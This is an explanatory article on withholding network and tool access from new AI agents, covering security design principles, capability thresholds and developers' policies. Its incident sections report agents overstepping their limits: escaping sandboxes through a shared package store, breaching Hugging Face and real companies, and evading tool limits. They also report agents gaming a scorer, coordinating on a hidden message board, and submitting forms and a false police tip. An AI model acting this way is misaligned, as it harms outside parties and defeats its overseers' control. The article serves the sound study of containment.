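# Withholding network and tool access from new AI agents by default, and granting it in stages with several approvers

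## What an agent can reach, and what default-off access means

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools. A tool is any function that lets the model act outside its own text, such as a web browser, a code runner or an email account. An agent can do harm only through what it can reach, and default-off access limits that reach by blocking everything that nobody has expressly granted. A developer who follows this rule starts a newly trained, highly capable agent with no tools, no passwords and no access to the internet or internal networks. The developer then widens access in steps, each based on evidence and agreed to by more than one party.

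Withholding access by default has been a rule in computer security for about sixty years, but AI developers have adopted it only recently and in part. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it was training its most capable models without live internet access, meaning the ability to send requests to real outside systems. Anthropic had already switched off live web access in its internal evaluations, according to *גם ההגנות לא הספיקו*, a report by the Israeli news site ynet.

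### How a model comes to act

A language model on its own produces only text. It becomes an agent when a developer wraps it in software that finds requests written in an agreed format and carries them out. Suppose someone asks an agent to draw a chart from a spreadsheet, and the computer it works on has no charting library. The model writes a command to install one. The surrounding software runs the command, usually in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what the agent's code can touch. The installer downloads the library from a package store (a server that holds ready-made software) and prints a confirmation or an error. The surrounding software adds that message to the text the model works from, and the model writes its next command, perhaps to open the spreadsheet. The cycle repeats until the model writes that it has finished or the surrounding software reaches a limit.

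In this loop the model has no direct access to the network. It can act only through the software around it, so that software is an obvious place to block actions. But one permitted action, such as running a script, can set off thousands of others that the software doesn't receive as separate requests. A second set of controls is therefore needed at the edge of the sandbox, where network connections leave it.

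An agent can also reach well beyond its list of tools. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company disabled the internet in its sandboxes for some tasks but let agents contact an internal package store to install software. The store had its own internet connection for fetching packages. Such a store is a shared service, a system that many sandboxes may contact, and this one was the weak point when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

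Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles the same chore in a different order. As OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes, setup scripts first run with full internet access and can install what the task needs. Only then does control pass to the agent, with the internet off unless the user turns it on. The agent gets its charting library without ever holding the connection that fetched it. (This works only if somebody can foresee which packages the task will need, which for a long and open-ended task may not be possible.)

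### The phases of a model's life

How much access an agent needs depends on what its developer is doing with it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 policy statement, divides a model's lifecycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Research includes training and evaluation, which need tools for different reasons.

The most relevant kind of training here is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a grader scores the outcome, and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model can hardly learn to use a browser this way without access to one. Casey Chu, who worked on OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, said in an interview that the team gives the model its tools, locks it "in a room" and leaves it to experiment (The Decoder, *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*). The same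 team could train agents on hundreds of thousands of virtual machines (simulated computers) at once. Staff could not watch that many attempts, so any limits have to work without a person watching.

Evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. An agent under test needs the tools that the tested skill involves, and may need a real or simulated network if the skill is finding something on one. To see a model's full ability, testers may also leave off the safeguards customers would meet. OpenAI did this in its 2026 cybersecurity evaluations to work out which safeguards a release would require. OpenAI also cautions, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, that models in development may not yet have completed safety and alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developer intends.

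In internal deployment, the developer's own staff use the model for practical work, before or without a public release. How useful an agent is to them depends largely on its access. A coding agent that cannot open the code repository, for example, is of little use. OpenAI's staff can connect models to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese-language summary of the November statement.

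Customers who use a publicly released agent want it to act on their behalf. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists a remote browser, a terminal for running code with limited network access, and connections to outside accounts such as Google Drive.

An agent's riskiest access along this path can come before public release, so a policy that began at release would miss it. A model in internal deployment can reach systems that no customer ever will, including the ones its developer uses to build and guard other models. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had regarded internal deployments and training runs of its most capable models as its highest-risk work, because both can combine advanced capabilities with tools, sensitive systems and networks.

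### Three principles from 1975

Engineers faced an earlier version of this problem when many people began to share one computer. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for deciding who and what can access stored information. The main complication, they observed, was that the "intruder" might be an otherwise legitimate user of the machine. An agent fits that description fairly well, because somebody gave it the task and the computer, and the worry is what it does beyond that task.

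Their principle of fail-safe defaults, which they credit to E. Glaser in 1965, is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." This makes mistakes easier to notice. The agent with the missing charting library works in a sandbox that refuses every connection except those on a list. If an engineer forgets to list the package store, the installation fails, someone complains, and the engineer fixes the list. If the sandbox instead allowed every connection except those on a list of forbidden ones, forgetting an address would not disrupt the agent's ordinary work, and the gap would stay open until something used it. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder’s 1975 Design Principles* compares the safe default to a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to enter and insiders may use only in an emergency.

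Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or an error, and it leaves fewer programs and users to investigate when a permission is misused. The agent drawing a chart needs to read from one package store for a few minutes. It does not need to upload packages or use the employee's own account. Handing over that account is often the easiest way to get an agent working, but it lets the agent do everything the employee can.

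Separation of privilege is the principle that a lock needing two keys, held by different people or organisations, is more robust than a lock needing one, because "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to defeat it. Saltzer and Schroeder attribute the point to R. Needham in 1973 and give bank safe-deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons as examples. For an agent, the principle means multi-party approval, in which no single person or body can grant access alone. A research team that wants the package store on the list needs agreement from somebody outside the team who has no stake in its deadline.

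The proposed policy needs all three, but a system can have one without the others. When OpenAI gave Codex internet access in June 2025, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that the feature was "off by default", which is a fail-safe default. *Codex agent internet access* (Willison, 2025) reproduces his post. OpenAI also recommends least privilege, advising users to allow only the domains and methods they need, but doesn't require it. There is no second key, because users can turn on the connection without anyone else's approval. That may be reasonable for a customer's coding task. The case for a second key depends on the size of the possible harm, so it is stronger for a model that can break into well-defended systems than for a tool that tidies up code.

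Saltzer and Schroeder described their design principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. They also called security a negative requirement, because proving that a system prevents all unauthorised use would require showing that its designers had anticipated every possible threat. Default-off access leaves designers fewer paths to consider, but it does not show whether they have found them all.

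### Air gaps, tool bans and refusals

Default-off access leaves network links in place and controls who may use them. People often confuse it with an air gap, in which no cable or radio link joins the machines to any outside network, so nobody can connect. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reported that OpenAI says it cannot isolate its research systems completely, because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections. According to ynet, the hard part is keeping those connections open for the work while stopping agents from using them to escape.

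The company has an interest in saying so, since an air gap would slow its research. However, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, has raised similar doubts. In comments to Fortune that also appear in *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, he said that air-gapping would mean stationing research teams at data centres around the world, and he questioned whether the added security would justify the cost. That judgement could change if the potential harm grew. Blocking access with software rules is cheaper, but it can fail through a configuration error, a risk that physical disconnection avoids.

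Default-off access is a starting position rather than a permanent ban on tools, and a developer can grant a tool without granting everything it could reach. OpenAI's agents in training still have browsers, computer-use tools and places to run code, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The browser opens onto an offline web, a searchable store of saved pages, so an agent can learn to search, click and fill in forms without sending anything to a real site.

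Of the three confusions, mistaking an access limit for a model's own refusal to act is the most consequential. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and a well-trained model may decline to go where it has no permission. But a refusal is text that the model produces, and it can vary between runs. OpenAI found that during the July breach, some agents turned away from the attack on ethical grounds while others carried on. An access limit is supposed to work whatever the model writes. EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* quotes a statement in which OpenAI now says that the boundary around an agent must hold "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it". Saltzer and Schroeder made the same distinction in 1975, when they wrote that mechanisms for preventing mistakes have little value as protection if a user can deliberately bypass them.

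Refusals still matter, because an access limit doesn't prevent an agent from doing harm with the access it has been granted. An agent with permission to send email can send a damaging email. Refusals therefore matter more as access widens. In internal deployment, where agents may reach live systems, OpenAI relies more heavily on the model's trained behaviour and on real-time monitoring, according to IT之家. The monitors are automated systems that read an agent's reasoning or actions and raise alerts. Default-off access is thus most effective early on, when the developer knows least about the model and has the least need to connect it to anything.

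### Four questions

A developer or regulator writing a default-off policy has to decide which agents it covers, which access it withholds, what evidence is needed to grant that access, and who must approve it.

Stricter safeguards usually start at a capability threshold, a measured or presumed level of ability. A policy also needs to define the stage of development or release at which they apply. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the deployment of a model that reaches the "High" level until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, regardless of release plans. If a threshold applies only at release, other rules must cover training, evaluation and internal deployment.

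Default-off access has to cover more than the internet. Internal networks, credentials, individual tools and contact with other agents are separate permissions, and an agent without one may still have the rest. Engadget reports that OpenAI has cut live internet access and now lets only authorised agents communicate with each other.

The least settled question is what evidence should justify wider access. OpenAI favours safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that an activity is safe enough in a stated setting. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models in development. It also calls full safety cases an aspiration and admits that making them as rigorous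 as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. When OpenAI announced the end of live internet access in training, it said the restriction would last until safeguards improved enough to justify more access, but Engadget noted that it did not describe those improvements. Without a stated test for lifting it, a default restriction may remain long after the reason for it has gone, or be dropped when it becomes inconvenient.

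Consulting advisers is different from requiring their approval. Under the 2025 OpenAI framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. Because leadership can reject its recommendations, the advisory group does not hold a key in the 1975 sense.

Another difficulty is that a user may be able to change their own permissions, which Saltzer and Schroeder explained with a user named O'Hara and a file named X. To find out whether O'Hara could ever read the file, one must check whether O'Hara has permission today, whether O'Hara can change the permissions, whether O'Hara can change who may change them, and so on. A coding agent with the right to edit its developer's configuration files could have a similar indirect route to the internet, although nobody decided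 to give it access.

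## The 2026 incidents and the argument drawn from them

In 2026, OpenAI's agents found an indirect route of this kind, through the package store to the internet. That year, agents running on Anthropic's Claude models also broke into real companies and misused real websites, but they used connections that someone had left open or deliberately allowed. Whether a default-off rule would have helped depends on what each developer meant its agents to reach.

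### Access refused but obtained: the Hugging Face breach

The breach happened during ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find a weakness in software and turn it into a working attack. An agent shows it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden string of text, called a flag. OpenAI ran the test without its product safeguards and relied on isolation to keep the agents away from real targets.

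OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes the intended isolation. Each run had its own sandbox with a command line and a way to install software, and OpenAI controlled the network boundary separately. But many sandboxes used the same credentials to log in to the internal package store.

The trouble began in training, two months before the breach. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on Google Drive files that the agent could not open offline. The agent kept trying, failed to reach the internet through the package store, and happened to leave a file there. On 12 May, another agent left a note in the store asking for a protein database file it was missing. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own. The agents were using credentials that OpenAI had given them, so exchanging notes did not itself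 require a break-in.

By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet through a flaw in the store. Around then, an internal team at OpenAI saw the messages and the forbidden internet access, but the company did not understand what they meant. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the store. A security alert the next day led responders to that run. They could see agents using the store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

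The store collapsed under the agents' activity on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the gaps it had found and restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. The next day, agents got out through the store again and rebuilt the message board.

On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials that their owners had exposed on the public internet, and posted them for the other agents. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (the programs that process users' datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single worker to administrator-level access across several clusters of servers in less than 13 hours.

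Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, a security alert exposed the agents' activity inside OpenAI, where they had also taken over a research cluster. Staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July and linked them to the intrusion. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

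Two researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had written. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files between them. About 700 of these agents joined the attack, a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched.

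According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce flags without solving the tasks. But after reading the published description of ExploitGym, they concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained a flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

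METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in credits for running OpenAI's models. It did not examine the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's response. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had AI agents do much of the reading, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. The researchers' account of the motives of the agents in the transcripts therefore deserves more caution than their count of the messages.

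The tasks themselves made agents more likely to cheat. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which may have no solution. These 198 were 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to use the message board.

The software around the model also made a large difference. After the breach, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model working on ExploitGym attacks systems it should leave alone. This tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that OpenAI uses in its products instead of the sparser research set-up. Because the figure is relative, it does not show how often the model still attacks. OpenAI attributes the drop to ChatGPT's set-up in its public summary, but to Codex's in one passage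 of the technical report, where it also calls the experiments preliminary.

### Access left on by mistake: Anthropic's security tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three incidents, spread over six runs. All three arose in exercises built by Irregular, an outside company that helps Anthropic test its models. Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other.

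In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the exercise's fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI removed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. No network barrier stood between Claude and these systems in any of the runs. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions.

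Anthropic's first search had missed some transcripts. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems, also during one of the partner's misconfigured exercises. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, examined 9.2 million of them more closely, and found nothing else as severe.

In September, Anthropic also changed its view of the cause. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It now concluded that the models had explained away good evidence that they were not in one, which it called biased reasoning, and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

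The new verdict rested partly on experiments in which Anthropic restarted a model partway through an incident and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it continued the attack in most reruns.

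Anthropic also simulated a misconfigured exercise. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were willing to in roughly 30%. The company is cautious about these figures because a model that claims to be in a simulation during such a test is correct.

### Access granted and misused: the report of 9 October

In other cases, Anthropic had deliberately given its agents access to the live web. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) sorts what they did there into four groups: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, accessing data that required a fee or an access token, and evading the limits of a page-fetching tool.

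Search Engine Journal gives several examples. Claude Mythos Preview hit an error while using a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw on the server, and ran commands there to finish its calculations. Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final step of a form but submitted it several times, apparently expecting another confirmation page. Mythos 5 twice obtained public data without paying the required fee, once in an evaluation and once while working for an Anthropic researcher.

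Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the security incidents. Even so, it switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. It had previously done this only for cybersecurity and some other high-risk tests. The restriction will last until the company confirms that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour. It has also dropped some public evaluations and taken others offline.

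ANI's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company's new blocking tools stopped all the known cases in testing. That is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like. The restriction on internet access applies to evaluations, so it would not have covered the researcher using Mythos 5 for ordinary work.

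OpenAI had similar problems in May. Some of its training runs allowed web access under central controls, and agents in those runs found and used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this to the July breach. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a test, and the model took unauthorised actions during that test.

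An incident on 18 June involving a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, is harder to classify. If the developer had given the agent live web access, the incident belongs with those involving the university server and the web forms. If the agent was supposed to be offline, a network barrier must have failed, as in the Hugging Face breach.

### What a default-off rule would have stopped

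A default-off rule helps most when access has been left on by mistake. Anthropic believes that its four security incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, but nobody had checked that they were. If the machines had refused connections by default, the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular would at worst have broken an exercise. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks its partners to run security evaluations without internet access by default and to verify the configuration before each one.

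The Hugging Face breach is less straightforward, because OpenAI had already refused its agents internet access. On 9 July, an agent broke out of its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked that attempt, but the agent then got out through the package store. A stricter rule that counted shared services as a form of access would have closed this route, and OpenAI removed the store from that research environment after the breach. It is unknown whether the agents would have found another way out. An OpenAI agent did get past a network restriction again on 20 September.

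A default-off rule can make the developer ask whether a task needs the live web, though it can't stop an agent from misusing access it has been given. One of Anthropic's research models submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. The task required only the practice copy. With the live web switched off, the mishap would have ended the task without sending anything to the government. A saved copy couldn't have replaced the university's analysis tool, because a saved page can't perform a calculation on the university's server.

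### The argument for withholding access first

Supporters of a default-off rule begin by arguing that developers do not yet know how a new model will behave, and the incidents support this. Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of misconduct this severe. The company had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real. OpenAI learned only when it looked back after the breach that its agents' unauthorised communication had become more serious during training.

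Anthropic adds, though, that biased reasoning and recklessness had appeared in milder forms in earlier models. Developers knew what kind of misbehaviour to expect but underestimated how far it would go. That underestimate is enough to support limiting access by default, because the limit has to cope with the worst a model might do. It also makes the limit harder to lift later, since offline tests may not show how a model behaves online. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, so the result is weak evidence of what they would do on the real internet.

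The next claim is that harm to outsiders cannot be undone, while a delay to research usually can be made up. Some of the harm in 2026 was reversible. Companies replaced stolen credentials and rebuilt servers. Philadelphia police had already marked a false tip from Claude as spam, according to *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026). But nobody can recall data that an agent has copied and published, and a company cannot start repairs until it knows about the damage, which in the case of Anthropic's January break-in was not until August.

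This makes a stronger case for restricting agents that can break into computer systems than agents that fill in forms. Anthropic nevertheless cut off both in its internal evaluations. The best justification is that a developer can't always tell in advance which kind of agent it has. Mythos Preview, for example, was using a scientific tool when it started attacking the server.

The argument also depends on access being easier to withhold than good behaviour is to guarantee. The Hugging Face breach is some evidence against this, because OpenAI tried to withhold access and failed. But withholding access can sometimes fail and still be the easier of the two. An engineer can list the services a sandbox may contact, remove most of them, and test the rest before a run begins. The list may be incomplete, but no comparable list exists of the situations in which a model might misbehave.

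OpenAI's 100-fold improvement looks like a good reply, since it came from changing the software and instructions around the model, but a low rate of misbehaviour can still produce a serious incident when a developer runs tens of thousands of agents. As a very crude calculation, if the same improvement had applied to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, seven would have remained, and a single agent found the 14 credentials and shared them with the rest.

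### If rewards and configuration were to blame

Some of the evidence suggests that developers should fix their training and test environments instead. OpenAI's training had rewarded the sort of behaviour that later caused trouble. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

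Anthropic tested this explanation by training a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack internal and outside systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. This is good evidence that bad rewards can cause such behaviour, although the model's targets were simulated.

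The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that the industry's problem is poor control over the places where developers test models without safeguards, rather than models escaping. All four of Anthropic's security incidents came from one partner's environments.

Anthropic's incidents are a good reason to configure new agents with network and tool access off by default, and there is little to dispute in this part of the argument.

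The explanation from rewards is also convincing, but developers have struggled to act on it. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in spring 2026, it flagged more than 10% of them for problems. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. OpenAI says the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. Bad rewards also don't explain everything. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, which did not become more common during training. Until developers can find faults in training more reliably, they need a barrier that works when training has gone wrong.

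However, OpenAI also found that agents were particularly likely to probe their surroundings when the tools or internet access they expected were missing. A developer who cuts off the internet without changing the tasks will make more of them impossible, and may end up rewarding agents for getting around the restriction.

Withholding access safely therefore requires checking that each task can still be done without it. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm that every challenge has a solution, and OpenAI is training its agents to stop and report a broken task. Copying the Google Drive files into the sandbox before the agent started might have been enough for the spreadsheet task of 8 May.

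## Which agents are covered: capability thresholds

The models in these incidents ranged in ability from an unreleased OpenAI model that could break into another company's servers to Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. A developer who withholds access from new agents has to decide whether the rule should cover both. The usual answer is to set a capability threshold, which reserves the strictest and most expensive safeguards for the most capable models.

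### How a capability leads to a safeguard

To set a threshold, a developer picks an ability that could lead to severe harm and describes how much of it would be dangerous. It then tests each model, compares the results with that description, and applies the safeguards for the level the model has reached. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) names three such abilities: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one at the Critical level could open new routes.

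Only models rated Critical need safeguards during development as well as before release. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, says that a High rating in cybersecurity probably also triggers safeguards against misbehaviour when OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale, and that OpenAI had not yet specified what a Critical rating would require.

OpenAI had to settle that in 2026, when it developed the model Astra. According to *Path to Astra*, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A model also qualifies if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target.

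OpenAI combined benchmarks with expert judgement. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI then built an internal version of the benchmark. On 1 September it announced that Astra was its first Critical model. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes safeguards including stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, monitoring of entire runs, and an alignment evaluation that can block internal use.

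These levels leave out some of the abilities that matter most for containing an agent. In 2025, OpenAI listed a model's ability to undermine safeguards, copy itself without help, and deliberately underperform in tests as subjects for research, but set no thresholds for them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to satisfy Californian and European law, has tiers for loss of control. A model reaches the middle tier if, among other things, it can reliably evade monitors that read its reasoning. But OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory, so they are a weak basis for deciding when to cut off an agent's network access.

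In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The framework's levels were still in use in November. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI rated its new security model Critical, up from High for the previous version.

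### Anthropic's threshold for access

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. Another concerns AI that could replace the company's whole research staff at a competitive cost or that doubles the pace of AI progress. None covers hacking, although Anthropic's most serious incidents of 2026 all happened during cybersecurity exercises.

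The remaining threshold is the most useful for a default-off rule because it depends partly on access. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. A model could cross this threshold without becoming more capable if its developer connected it to more systems. The developer would therefore need to check the threshold whenever it widened a model's access, as well as when it finished a model. However, the harm in question is sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a global catastrophe, and a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably fall well short of that.

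Crossing a threshold also has less definite consequences under Anthropic's policy than it once did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, the policy has separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

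For misaligned systems, the industry recommendation is that a developer make a strong argument that its AI will not carry out such sabotage. That argument would likely rely partly on internal restrictions on the AI. Anthropic itself plans to report on its models' capabilities, tendencies and monitoring. It says it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so engineers have no fixed point at which to disconnect anything.

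### OpenAI's August tiers

On 18 August, about five weeks after the breach, OpenAI announced new requirements for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship at the time. It now monitors all reinforcement-learning training and evaluations involving tools for these models. Sol had a High rating, according to SiliconANGLE. OpenAI's framework generally requires safeguards at that level only before release, whereas the new requirements apply during development.

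OpenAI monitors every use of Astra with tools, including uses outside training and evaluation, and requires its strictest security for all Astra workloads. When it announced the tiers, a significant number of those workloads were still on hold until OpenAI could move them to environments that met this standard. OpenAI also requires this security for specialised cyber models and any other cyber-related work, regardless of the model used.

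For the Sol tier, staff decide whether a new model is at least as capable as one they already know, which is easier than deciding whether it could defeat many well-protected systems. OpenAI's post gives no test for comparing the models' capabilities. The tier for cyber work is simpler still, because it depends on the job rather than the model.

### A new model has no results

No one can tell whether a model meets a capability threshold until its capabilities have been measured. But training and testing both involve tools, so a model starts using them before testing is complete, and its abilities keep changing as training continues.

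A developer can restrict a model once a test shows that it is dangerous, or presume that it is dangerous and restrict it until a test shows otherwise. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at a level of ability *T*. Its test score, *s*, is a lower bound on its ability. OpenAI's governance framework treats the results of a single round of testing this way, because better software or prompting may later draw out more ability. To be confident that the model is below *T*, the developer needs an upper estimate, *u*, which adds a safety margin to *s*.

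Under the positive-test rule, the developer restricts the model if its score *s* is at least the threshold *T*. Under the presumption rule, the developer restricts the model unless the upper estimate *u* is below *T*. The rules give the same result for models that are clearly dangerous or clearly safe, and different results when *T* lies between *s* and *u*. A new model has neither figure, so the positive-test rule leaves it unrestricted, while the presumption rule keeps it offline.

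OpenAI has moved towards the presumption rule. In December 2025 it was assuming that new models could pose a High risk, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk* (2025). OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. That day, OpenAI began to require monitoring of all Astra's tool use, 25 days before it announced a positive finding. Under a strict positive-test rule, the requirement would not have covered Astra's ordinary tool use during those 25 days.

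Even so, OpenAI acted only after several days of evaluations had shown large gains in coding and cybersecurity. A full presumption against access would have applied from Astra's first use of a tool. The company's November policy comes closer to that. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access because it is less certain of their alignment during training, and it requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

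The presumption rule has weaknesses. A test can't provide an upper estimate of a model's capability if the model scores 100%, so a model could remain restricted because the tests are too easy. A model that deliberately underperforms could produce an estimate that is too low. A negative result can also become outdated when the developer trains the model further or gives it better tools. For network access, the presumption is still the better rule because the model can continue to learn offline until the result is available, and the developer doesn't have to put other people's systems at risk before running the test.

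Developers could shorten the wait by using a measure that is available earlier. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The usual calculation averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, so a lower result means better prediction. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, describes the measure as essentially the loss from pretraining, the phase in which a model learns from text before it learns to act as an agent. A developer could therefore have the figure before the model received any tools.

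The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures for log-perplexity, which were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Powerful abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and OpenAI expects more between about 0.68 and 0.7. But Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity does not correspond directly to particular tasks, that developers use different test data, and that letting a model reason at length makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity. An agent may therefore gain much of what makes it dangerous after its perplexity is measured.

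OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, supports using perplexity alongside other evaluations to set shared thresholds, though it gives no figure for the first threshold. Perplexity would be a reasonable way to choose which models to presume dangerous when granting access, but a poor way to establish that a model is safe enough to be given it.

### A capable model below the line, and a small one online

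The safeguard requirements in OpenAI's framework did not apply to the model responsible for the July breach. Axios reports that this model was unreleased and was not Astra. The framework requires safeguards during development only for models rated Critical, and the earlier model cannot have had that rating because Astra was the first to receive it. The framework also requires safeguards before release, but the model was still in testing.

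A lower threshold would not necessarily have prevented the breach, because OpenAI had isolated its agents anyway. The August tiers would have required more. ExploitGym would have needed the strictest security whatever the model's rating, because it was cyber work. OpenAI would also have had to monitor the evaluation if the model was at least as capable as Sol.

Claude Haiku 4.5 is harder to classify by capability threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) places it in the "small, fast model class" but also calls it particularly effective at using a computer. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Haiku inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide, Haiku filled in the tip form, claiming to remember someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. Search Engine Journal notes that the page described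 no suspect. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks Haiku was producing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone.

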